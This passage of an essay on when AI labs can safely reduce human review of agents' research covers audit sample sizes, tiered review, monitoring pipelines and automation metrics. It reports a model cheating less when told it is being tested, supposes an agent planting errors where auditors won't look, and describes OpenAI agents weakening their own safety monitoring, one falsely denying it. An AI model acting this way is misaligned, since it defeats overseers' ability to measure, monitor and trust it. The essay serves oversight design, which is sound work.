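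A small experiment on the related model Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, peralice began the instructions with a line telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
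|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. If the same pattern held more widely, a lab that tested Fable 5.2 on tasks it recognised could underestimate its cheating rate by a factor of about five. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, despite cheating very little on most of peralice's purpose-built tests.

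Labs could run the same comparison on their own safety tests by adding an explicit cue and measuring the change. A large change would be a clear warning, but a small one would be harder to interpret because the model might already have suspected a test without the cue.

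## How could anyone show that human review is no longer needed?

A lab that wants to stop reviewing its agents' work needs evidence from the work itself, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The lab can get this evidence by having auditors keep checking a random sample of accepted outputs thoroughly after the agents have finished. The share they find to be wrong is an estimate of the error rate for everything the lab accepted. However, showing that an error rate is very low takes a very large sample.

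### The rule of three

Suppose auditors check n outputs and find no errors. The true error rate p may still be above zero, because the sample could have missed the errors by luck. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that the lab can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives pn = −ln(0.05), which is about 3, so

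p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a lab that finds no errors in 300 audits can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

The number of audits a lab needs depends on its reliability threshold. In the earlier example, with $200 reviews that catch 60% of errors and a loss of $5,000 per uncaught error, the threshold was one error in 15 outputs. If an uncaught error costs $1 million, the threshold is one error in 3,000 outputs. Showing that the error rate is below that threshold takes 3 × 3,000 = 9,000 audits that find no errors.

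That figure assumes auditors catch every error. If they catch only 60%, each audit has a 0.6p chance of finding an error, so the upper bound rises to 3/(0.6n), or 5/n. The lab then needs 5 × 3,000 = 15,000 clean audits.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Threshold | Clean audits if auditors catch everything | Clean audits if auditors catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 15 | 45 | 75 |
| $1 million | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 |

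At $200 each, 15,000 audits would cost $3 million. The audits also have to find no errors, because a single error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Even with perfect auditors, a lab that wanted to allow for one error would need to plan about 14,000 audits instead of 9,000.

### Deciding when to stop

Factories use acceptance sampling to judge a batch of products without inspecting every item. An inspector checks a fixed number of items and accepts the batch if few enough are defective. Suppose a lab would leave a class of outputs unreviewed if 1% were wrong, but not if 5% were. It could check 185 outputs and stop reviewing the class if it found four errors or fewer. This rule would lead to the right decision at least 95% of the time at either error rate.

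A sequential test usually needs fewer checks than a test with a fixed sample size, because the lab decides after each check whether to stop. The lab tracks the probability of the results so far at a 5% error rate, divided by their probability at a 1% error rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each wrong output multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each sound output multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The lab drops human review if the ratio falls to 1/19 (about 0.053) and keeps it if the ratio reaches 19. These limits keep the chance of a wrong decision to about 5%, whether the true error rate is 5% or 1%.

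| Outputs checked | Latest results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | All sound | 0.29 |
| 31 | One wrong | 1.45 |
| 81 | 50 more sound | 0.18 |
| 112 | 31 more sound | 0.051, so the lab drops review |

With no errors, the test would have ended after 72 outputs. With errors at outputs 12, 20 and 33, the ratio would have reached 36, and the lab would have kept human review.

Ambiguous results could keep the test going for a long time, so *A New Sampling Method Base on Sequential Tests with Fixed Sample Size* (2024) caps the number of checks. If a lab reaches the cap without a clear answer, it could sensibly go back to reviewing everything. In the election audits that *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) compares, officials similarly count every ballot by hand if they don't find enough evidence to certify the result.

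The lab has to choose its stopping rule in advance. If it recalculated an ordinary 95% bound after every output and stopped as soon as the bound met its target, it would pass bad work more than 5% of the time.

### Moving work from people to AI

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose using audits to decide whether people or AI should review each kind of result. A field would move a kind of result from human to AI review once audits of the field's own results showed that the current model judged them no worse than people did. It would publish the error rate, the model and the date, repeat the audit whenever the models changed, and return the work to people if the AI failed an audit. Fields could demand more evidence where mistakes are damaging or hard to reverse. They could also keep human reviewers for other reasons, such as maintaining human understanding of the field, but should state those reasons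 openly.

The proposal compares AI with actual human review, which is fair because human reviewers miss so much. But "no worse" needs a precise meaning. Suppose people find 30% of a set of planted errors and AI finds 40%. With 300 planted errors for each, the 95% confidence interval for AI's advantage is about 2 to 18 percentage points, so AI is very probably better. With only 50 each, the interval is about −9 to 29 points, so AI could be noticeably worse.

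Rosset and colleagues built a verifier that agrees with human labels as often as people agree with each other. That isn't enough to show that human review is no longer needed, because agreement with people is a weaker test, as the NeurIPS experiments showed.

### Errors that auditors miss

An audit can't count errors that nobody recognises, so a lab should test its auditors with planted errors. If the auditors find 30 of 50, their estimated detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 48%. At that rate, the earlier example would require about 19,000 clean audits instead of 15,000.

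The planted errors should resemble real ones, because an auditor who spots altered numbers may still overlook a missing experiment. Errors that came to light after the lab accepted a result are good ones to plant, because at least one reviewer has already missed them.

### New models

An audit record applies only to the system that was audited. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives guarantees for systems that search a collection for relevant items, but they hold only if developers finalize the system before seeing the audit results. A lab that changes its agents in response to an audit therefore needs a fresh sample to measure the new error rate.

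This matters most for high-stakes work. At 100 audits a day, 15,000 audits take 150 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model could be out of date long before its audit ended. The 75 audits for the less serious kind of error would take less than a day, so a lab could repeat them for every new model.

The later outcomes of results that one model reviewed can help a lab test the next model. A failed replication may come too late to help evaluate the model that approved the result, but the lab can add the result to an archive of those whose correct verdict is now known. Each new reviewing model can then judge the archived results without seeing the outcomes. This test doesn't cover new kinds of mistakes that newer agents might make, so the lab would still need to audit their work, perhaps heavily at first.

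Few such archives seem to exist. Chan and colleagues found little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. They recommend that companies look back at how well their oversight worked, but rank this among the most laborious measurements they propose.

### Rare errors with large consequences

Even a long error-free record may not rule out an unacceptable loss. If auditors who never miss an error found none in 9,000 outputs, the error rate could still be one in 3,000. If each error cost $50 million, the expected loss at that rate would be almost $17,000 per output, so a $200 review would still be well worth its cost.

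Risk-weighted sampling directs more of the audits to outputs where an error would do more harm. Suppose a lab can audit 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and 500 of the outputs could cause serious harm. A simple random sample would include about 50 of those 500, so even if all 50 were sound, the upper bound on that group's error rate would be about 6%. The lab could instead audit all 500 and spread the other 500 audits over the remaining outputs. That would leave no sampling uncertainty about the high-risk group, while the bound for the rest would rise only from about 0.3% to 0.6%.

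*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) describes a related method for company accounts. An AI system's predictions help determine which transactions people check next, and the audit ends when the remaining uncertainty is small enough. Such methods depend on knowing where the risks are, so they offer little protection against a disaster that starts with an ordinary-looking change.

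### Errors where audits don't look

Auditors who read only finished papers will miss some errors in the code. An agent trying to deceive its reviewers could also put errors wherever it expected nobody to check. Choosing outputs to audit at random after the work is finished makes this harder, but doesn't prevent it. If auditors sample 5% of outputs and catch 60% of the errors in them, any one error has a 3% chance of being caught. An agent that planted 100 errors would have a 95% chance of being caught at least once, but an agent that planted a single error would probably succeed. Monitoring agents while they work gives a lab another chance to catch such an error.

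A lab can find errors without knowing where to look by giving the same question and data to a human-only team that never sees the agents' work. If the team reaches a different conclusion, someone investigates why. Doing this for every project would defeat the purpose of automation, so a lab could do it only for a small random sample. As with a failed replication, a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong.

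### Teams that have dropped human review

Some software companies already let AI approve certain code changes without a human reviewer, and they have published some of the results.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, ran a trial in which some changes to the code behind its own website could merge without human review. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes an AI classifier that labels each change as high or low risk. High-risk changes still need a human reviewer. Before the trial, the company decided to end it if engineers had to undo more than 5.1% of changes, three times the usual rate.

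Engineers undid none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the share of unreviewed changes undone at 0.45%, and Vercel's more cautious formula puts it at 0.6%. The difference between the groups is too small to show that skipping review helped or hurt. If review made no difference, both undone changes would still be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Engineers could also choose to have a low-risk change reviewed, so the two groups may not have been equally risky.

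The trial did free people to look at riskier work, and the average wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 to 9.0 hours. One change caused an incident that forced Vercel to restore an older version of the site. The classifier had labelled that change high risk, but a human reviewer approved it. The classifier labels 92% of security changes as high risk, so some of the other 8% could skip review if no other rule stops them.

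*AI is approving our pull requests*, by the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that AI approves more than 19% of the company's code changes without a human reviewer. A pilot of just over 100 changes had no reversals, but the true reversal rate could still be as high as about 3%. Intercom normally reverses about 0.5% of AI-written changes to its backend code. At that rate, 100 changes would have no reversals about 60% of the time, so the pilot was too small to provide much evidence about the AI reviewer.

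Meta has by far the largest record. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that combines fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer. RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, some of which people reviewed afterwards. Meta reversed the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

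But RADAR selects safe changes, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the rest, even if human review had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and that incidents and reversals don't capture every kind of harm.

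Meta also has a rule similar to Gusev and Bernal Neira's for moving work back to people. Engineers give its coding agent reusable instructions for particular kinds of change. To qualify for automatic merging, each set of instructions needs 60 days without an incident, few reversals and a minimum number of merged changes. Meta can permanently block any set that causes an incident.

The practice has since reached software that AI researchers use. In May 2026, PyTorch (2026) announced plans for an open-source version of RADAR, limited to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files involved. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that by November an AI reviewer could approve those maintainers' changes, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have described similar schemes in which people still review risky changes.

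Not everyone in the industry accepts this. Osmani, who writes about software engineering, quotes Greg Foster of the code-review company Graphite as saying that shipping code no person has read or understood is "a huge risk". The companies' results don't refute Foster, because an error that nobody notices is never recorded as a reversal or an incident, and without a reviewer there is one fewer person who might notice it.

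A randomised trial would give better evidence than any of these records. A company could send half of its eligible changes to human reviewers and let the rest skip review. Auditors would then check samples from both groups without knowing which changes had been reviewed. If 0.4% of reviewed changes were faulty, auditors would need to check about 6,000 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect enough changes almost immediately, though auditing them would take much longer.

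## Should a small experiment and a frontier training run get the same review?

A wrong result from a small experiment may waste a few minutes of computing, while a wrong decision about a frontier model, one of the most capable that a company can build, could waste months of training or harm people outside the company. The threshold formula therefore supports much stricter review of decisions about frontier models. But those decisions rest on thousands of small experiments, so a lab can't decide how much review an experiment needs by looking at that experiment alone.

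### Three thresholds

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors in every kind of work. With the costs below, the formula p* = c / (dL) gives these thresholds.

| What people review | Cost of a review | Loss from an uncaught error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small, reversible experiment | $20 | $100 | 1 in 3 |
| A change to shared training code | $200 | $100,000 | 1 in 300 |
| A decision to train or release a frontier model | $300,000 | $5 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

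These figures are illustrative. The $20 buys about ten minutes of an engineer's time, and the $300,000 pays a team for several weeks. The $5 billion is the combined loss from a wasted training run, lost time and harm to users. If the only loss were a $500 million run, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000. Some possible harms, such as many deaths, have no sensible price, and a lab would need an absolute limit for those.

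Reviewing the frontier run costs 15,000 times as much as glancing at the small experiment, but the possible loss is 50 million times as large. The tolerable error rate is therefore more than 3,000 times lower.

The evidence a lab needs grows just as fast. If auditors also catch 60% of errors, 14 audits that find no errors would show with 95% confidence that the error rate in small experiments was below its threshold. Shared code would need about 1,500 such audits and frontier decisions about 50,000. A company that made ten frontier decisions a year would need 5,000 years to collect 50,000, so no audit record could justify leaving those decisions to AI.

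An audit record could not show that people make frontier decisions reliably enough, either. The argument for keeping people involved is that their review costs very little compared with the possible loss, and that somebody has to answer for the outcome.

### Reversibility, reach and delay

The $100,000 loss in the table could come from a faulty change to shared training code that 20 runs a day use, if each affected run wastes $200 and nobody notices for 25 days. If an automatic test exposed the fault within a day, the loss would fall to $4,000 and the threshold would rise to 1 in 12. The lab could then tolerate 25 times as many errors without review, even though its agents were no more reliable.

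A task's cost is a poor guide to how much review it needs. A $50,000 experiment that nothing else depends on can waste about $50,000. Changing one default setting costs almost nothing, but if the new value is wrong, every later run may inherit the mistake.

Noticing a mistake quickly helps only if the lab can undo it. Engineers can restore old code and repeat the affected runs. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people can copy them and the company can't get them back. Auditors can therefore check a sample of reversible work after it's done, but they need to review irreversible decisions beforehand.

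### The case for tiers

Reviewing everything equally would waste most of the reviewers' time. Suppose a lab has $200,000 to spend on review. If it reviews 10,000 small experiments, of which 10% are wrong, it prevents $60,000 of losses. If it instead reviews 1,000 changes to shared code, of which 2% are wrong, it prevents $1.2 million.

AI companies were already using small experiments to catch bugs before large runs when agents did little of the work. In March 2024, the research organisation Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), researchers remove most bugs at small scale before attempting a larger run, so they lose little time to bugs in large experiments. Writing the code tends to be most of the work in a small experiment. Agents reduce that work, which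 makes small tests more attractive, but human review could then become the largest part of each one.

The interviews give limited support for dropping review of small experiments. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and asked them about an imaginary company with 30 fast AI copies of every employee. The people who removed bugs at small scale were also doing some of the checking that a lab would drop.

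A small test can also run perfectly and still miss some errors. One researcher's broad definition of bugs includes misguided questions, which correct code doesn't fix. Good ideas can also fail in small tests. Forethought gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

### How a small mistake reaches a large run

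The main objection to tiered review is that many unreviewed small results feed into one large decision. Suppose an agent finds that a higher learning rate speeds up the training of a small language model. The gain came from a lucky seed, but nobody reviews the experiment because it cost only $100, and the agent saves the higher rate as the default.

A second agent tests an unrelated change on models of three sizes, using the default learning rate each time, and finds that the change helps. A third agent combines hundreds of results into a recipe for the next frontier model. It lists the higher learning rate as tested at three sizes, although no run on the larger models compared it with the old rate. The person who approves the recipe sees consistent evidence for every setting.

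The frontier run then trains 1% less efficiently than it could have, which wastes $5 million on a $500 million run. Nobody notices, because the company has no second run at the old rate to compare it with.

A recipe can contain many such settings. If it depends on 40 small results and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is an 87% chance that at least one is wrong. Most of those mistakes might do little harm, but the person approving the recipe couldn't tell which ones mattered.

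If one in 1,000 small experiments ends up in a frontier recipe, where a mistake costs $5 million, the average loss from a wrong result is about $5,100 instead of $100. Review then becomes worthwhile when the chance of error is about 1 in 150, down from 1 in 3.

A lab can check a small experiment's result just before something larger relies on it, rather than having people read every small experiment. For $5,000, agents might repeat the comparison with new seeds and two model sizes, while a person traces the evidence back to the original runs. Because only one result in 1,000 gets this far, the check adds an average of $5 to the cost of each small experiment, compared with $20 for reviewing them all.

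If the later check catches 90% of errors, the average loss from a wrong small result falls to about $600, and the threshold for reviewing every experiment rises back to 1 in 18. For this to work, software has to record which results each setting depends on. The check doesn't recover good ideas that the lab discarded because of a faulty experiment.

### How companies review training and release

OpenAI's rules become stricter as a model gets closer to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release, and the company requires a review before a model enters the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. It tests a model's alignment before staff use it, then monitors its behaviour closely. At release, it adds protections against misuse by outsiders.

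Training can be risky even before anyone decides to release a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) therefore argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that new capabilities make such arguments hard to make rigorous.

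These gates can delay major work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned frontier run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

Anthropic is experimenting with a limit on what a new model can affect. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

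Amodei presents the wait as a small step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but a lab could also use the time to audit the new model on other work. At 100 audits a day, it could complete 1,400 in 14 days. If auditors typically catch 60% of errors and they found none, the lab could rule out an error rate above about 1 in 280. That is close to the example's threshold for shared training code, but far from the one for frontier decisions.

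Amodei also proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. That would allow 6,000 to 9,000 audits and lower the bound to between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 1,800.

Critics have mostly judged the 14-day wait as a way to slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay automation by about two months. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calls 14 days wholly inadequate. Even if self-improving AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous capabilities, the waits would total only 84 days.

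### Monitoring between the gates

Reviews before training and release don't cover what agents do in between. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. The paper also introduces a measure of how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators track these measures too.

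With this much agent activity, AI monitors have to read most of the transcripts and pass only a few to people. The share that reaches a person is easy to misread. Suppose agents produce a million transcripts a month, and 100 of them contain a serious unauthorised action. An AI monitor flags 90 of those 100 and about 10,000 harmless ones. A second AI model reads the flagged transcripts and sends 200 of them to people.

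People then see about 2% of the flagged transcripts and 0.02% of the total. The system works fairly well if those 200 transcripts include 80 of the serious cases and badly if they include only 20, but the 2% figure is the same either way. A lab therefore needs to know how many serious cases the monitors miss or filter out.

Randomly sampling the transcripts that people don't see is a poor way to estimate how many serious cases are missed, because even in the better case only about one in 50,000 of them is serious. The lab could instead plant serious cases and count how many reach a person.

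### Routine tasks with unexpected stakes

Tiered review works only if a lab can tell in advance which tasks are risky. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents may have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation.

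Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both cases arose during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't consider them its most severe incidents. Anyone who sorted the tasks by their instructions would probably have put them in a low tier, but the agents' actions affected a system that many other checks depend on.

Weaker monitoring also makes other mistakes more expensive because they go unnoticed for longer. If the fault in the shared training code lasted 50 days instead of 25, the loss would double to $200,000 and the threshold would fall to 1 in 600.

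A few misjudged tasks can also change the threshold for a whole tier, because rare disasters raise the average loss per error. If one error in 1,000 among the small experiments caused $1 million of damage, the threshold would fall from 1 in 3 to 1 in 33.

A lab can reduce this risk by choosing the tier based on what an agent is able to change, regardless of its instructions. An agent running small experiments doesn't need write access to the monitoring system or the shared scoring code. If a task requires changing protected files, software can stop the agent until a person approves, though this protects only the systems that people thought to list.

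Sorting individual actions into tiers can also miss their combined effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that steps that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would approve. When staff tried a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to write new tests. A person or an automated system therefore has to assess the combined result of a long task as well as its steps.

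### An outside check on Anthropic's risk report

Companies have commercial reasons to judge their own risks favourably, so the most serious decisions also need outside reviewers. METR has twice reviewed the conclusions about automated research in Anthropic's risk reports. In the first report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

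Anthropic's second report, from August 2026, rated the risk as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company sounded less sure than before and that its best tests of research tasks had become too easy to measure further progress.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR this time agreed with the overall rating that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so the low rating didn't settle whether Anthropic should already have been treating them more cautiously.

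METR saw a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data, so its agreement counts for more than that of a reader who saw only the public version. But other people can't check much of its reasoning. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

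According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the companion study estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when AI research plausibly progresses twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's public findings that it already has.

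METR published its review 113 days after the date it covered, and the company could use the models throughout that time. An outside review that late can't prevent a mistake in the current decision, though it can improve the next one. Evaluators working inside the company could report sooner, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some.

### What the law requires

No law discussed in these companies' proposals and policies clearly requires a person to approve each frontier training run. OpenAI (2026) identifies two relevant sets of rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. California's act requires large developers to publish how they consider risk assessments when deciding to release a frontier model or use it extensively in-house, but it lets them choose who makes that decision.

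Amodei wants legislation to go further. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes over such decisions, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature.

For now, company policy assigns many of these decisions to people. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. But OpenAI can rewrite that policy. In August 2026, it described the original 2023 version as obsolete for AI systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber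 Threshold*.

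## Do people who only verify still count as research labour?

Rules that require human approval also make it harder to say whether AI research is fully automated. Suppose agents at a lab choose, run and write up every experiment, and the lab's 20 researchers only read the results and approve or reject them. All their work is verification labour, which means judging research outputs instead of producing them. The lab has already automated its research if that labour doesn't count as research, but otherwise it still depends on human researchers.

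### Epoch AI's scale

In June 2026, Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1: Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with lookups | The work, much as before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
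| 3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and combine the pieces |
| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

The lab with 20 reviewers would be at level 4 however good its agents were. If it cancelled the approvals, it would move to level 5 without its agents getting any better.

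The rating also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Epoch AI tried to split any task whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times. By that rule, "write and approve a code change" should be two tasks, and the writing could reach level 5 while people still did all the approving. Half of the lab's tasks would then count as autonomous, even though the work itself hadn't changed. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and invites others to improve the list.

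### Anthropic's index

Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

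By this measure, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

Two Claude models may make the same mistakes, so the second is a weak check on the first. Both also depend on written records, and agents leave far more of those than people who are thinking or talking, which could inflate AI's apparent share of the work. Anthropic could test for this by asking employees to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

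The zero at level 5 could mean that agents can't do any of the tasks alone or that Anthropic doesn't let them, and even a perfect rater couldn't tell which. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast based on the index, Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. But if Anthropic kept requiring human approval, its work could stay at level 4 long after the agents could work without it.

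It is also unclear how much review is compatible with "little or no human involvement". According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them go to people. At half an hour each, reading those would take 25 hours a week. If that were the only human checking, it would be odd to say that one part-time reviewer kept the whole company's research from being autonomous.

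### What would happen without people

Other definitions are based on how much progress would slow if the people left. Ajeya Cotra defines three such milestones on the blog Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches adequacy when it can make any progress at all without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when research would go faster without people. Cotra compares supremacy to chess, where a human partner hurts a computer's play unless they defer to it on every move.

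Cotra defines full automation as a point a little beyond parity, at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% figure pretty arbitrary.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), defines the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. It forecasts this for 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

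These definitions give different results for labs where people only review. Suppose the best human team, working without AI, would make only 10% as much progress as each lab in the table makes now.

| | Agents get stuck without reviewers | Reviewers catch costly mistakes | Reviewers approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress without reviewers | 0% of current pace | 60% | 102% |
| Epoch AI's scale | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
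| Adequacy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slowdown below 25% | No | No | Yes |
| Supremacy | No | No | Yes |

The lab whose reviewers catch serious mistakes has a superhuman AI researcher by the AI Futures Project's definition, yet it would lose 40% of its progress if it fired the reviewers. Both can be true because the definition doesn't measure what people add to a team that already has AI. A company could therefore truthfully announce a superhuman AI researcher and still have good reason to keep every reviewer. Cotra's 25% test is better for deciding whether reviewers matter, while Epoch AI's scale is better for describing who does what.

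### For and against counting reviewers

People already count some verification as research. A professor whose students run every experiment still does research by reading the results and sending back the flawed ones. Spotting flaws in an experiment takes much of the same knowledge as designing one.

Reviewers' time is also scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for agents' output. By August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour of employees' work. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents wrote. At that rate, someone reading full-time could keep up with only twice as much output. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and hiring managers increasingly look for judgment and autonomy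 over technical expertise. If hiring another good reviewer lets a lab use more of its agents' work, that reviewer adds to output much as another scientist would have before.

But people can limit output without contributing to it. Suppose a lab requires a signature on every experiment, and the people who sign don't read what they sign. Hiring more of them would speed up research, but so would dropping the rule. Chan and colleagues warn that human approval can be perfunctory, so a list of what agents may do without permission doesn't show how much people control.

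A company may also want human approval for reasons that have little to do with research output, such as keeping control of a powerful model. That can be a good reason to employ reviewers, but it makes their job more like a safety inspector's than a scientist's.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full automation as a future in which AI systems build their own successors and computing power determines the pace. People would probably spend most of their effort on oversight, validation and verification. If they approved each output, that future would be at level 4 on Anthropic's own index.

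### Removing the reviewers

A lab could find out whether its reviewers contribute to research by removing them and seeing whether the work gets worse or slower. It would keep its other policies the same, including the agents' budgets, permissions and automatic tests, and have software grant every approval that a person used to give. If the lab still required human approval, all work would stop, and even reviewers who had signed without reading would seem indispensable.

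Chan and colleagues recommend a similar experiment comparing AI-only, human-only and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If the people in mixed teams mostly oversee the AI and those teams do better than AI-only teams, oversight is still improving the work.

A lab could run the test on its own work by adapting the randomised trial suggested earlier for code changes, using small, reversible projects instead. Reviewers would judge every project, but in a randomly chosen half the agents would carry on regardless of the verdict. The table shows one possible outcome.

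| | With reviewers | Without reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results kept per month | 100 | 120 |
| Share wrong | 5% | 25% |
| Sound results per month | 95 | 90 |

These reviewers slow the work down, but they are doing research labour because they increase the number of sound results and cut the number of wrong ones from 30 to five. If only 6% of the unreviewed results were wrong, the lab would get about 113 sound results without reviewers, and adding reviewers would mainly slow it down.

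Reviewers often do more than verify. A comment such as "try a smaller learning rate" gives the agent a new idea, so removing the reviewer also removes some guidance. A lab comparing agents with and without reviewers could add a third group whose reviewers can only accept or reject. If that group did as well as the one with full comments, verification alone would explain the benefit of having reviewers.

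The trial has to last long enough for mistakes that were accepted to affect later work, and it would probably not show how much reviewers help prevent rare disasters. It is also unsuitable for decisions about frontier models, where a lab could still need reviewers even if they added nothing to its small experiments.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a rule from computing about how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. Anthropic applies the same logic to organisations, including its own backlog of code waiting for human review. If people still do a share h of the original labour and AI does the rest a times faster, then

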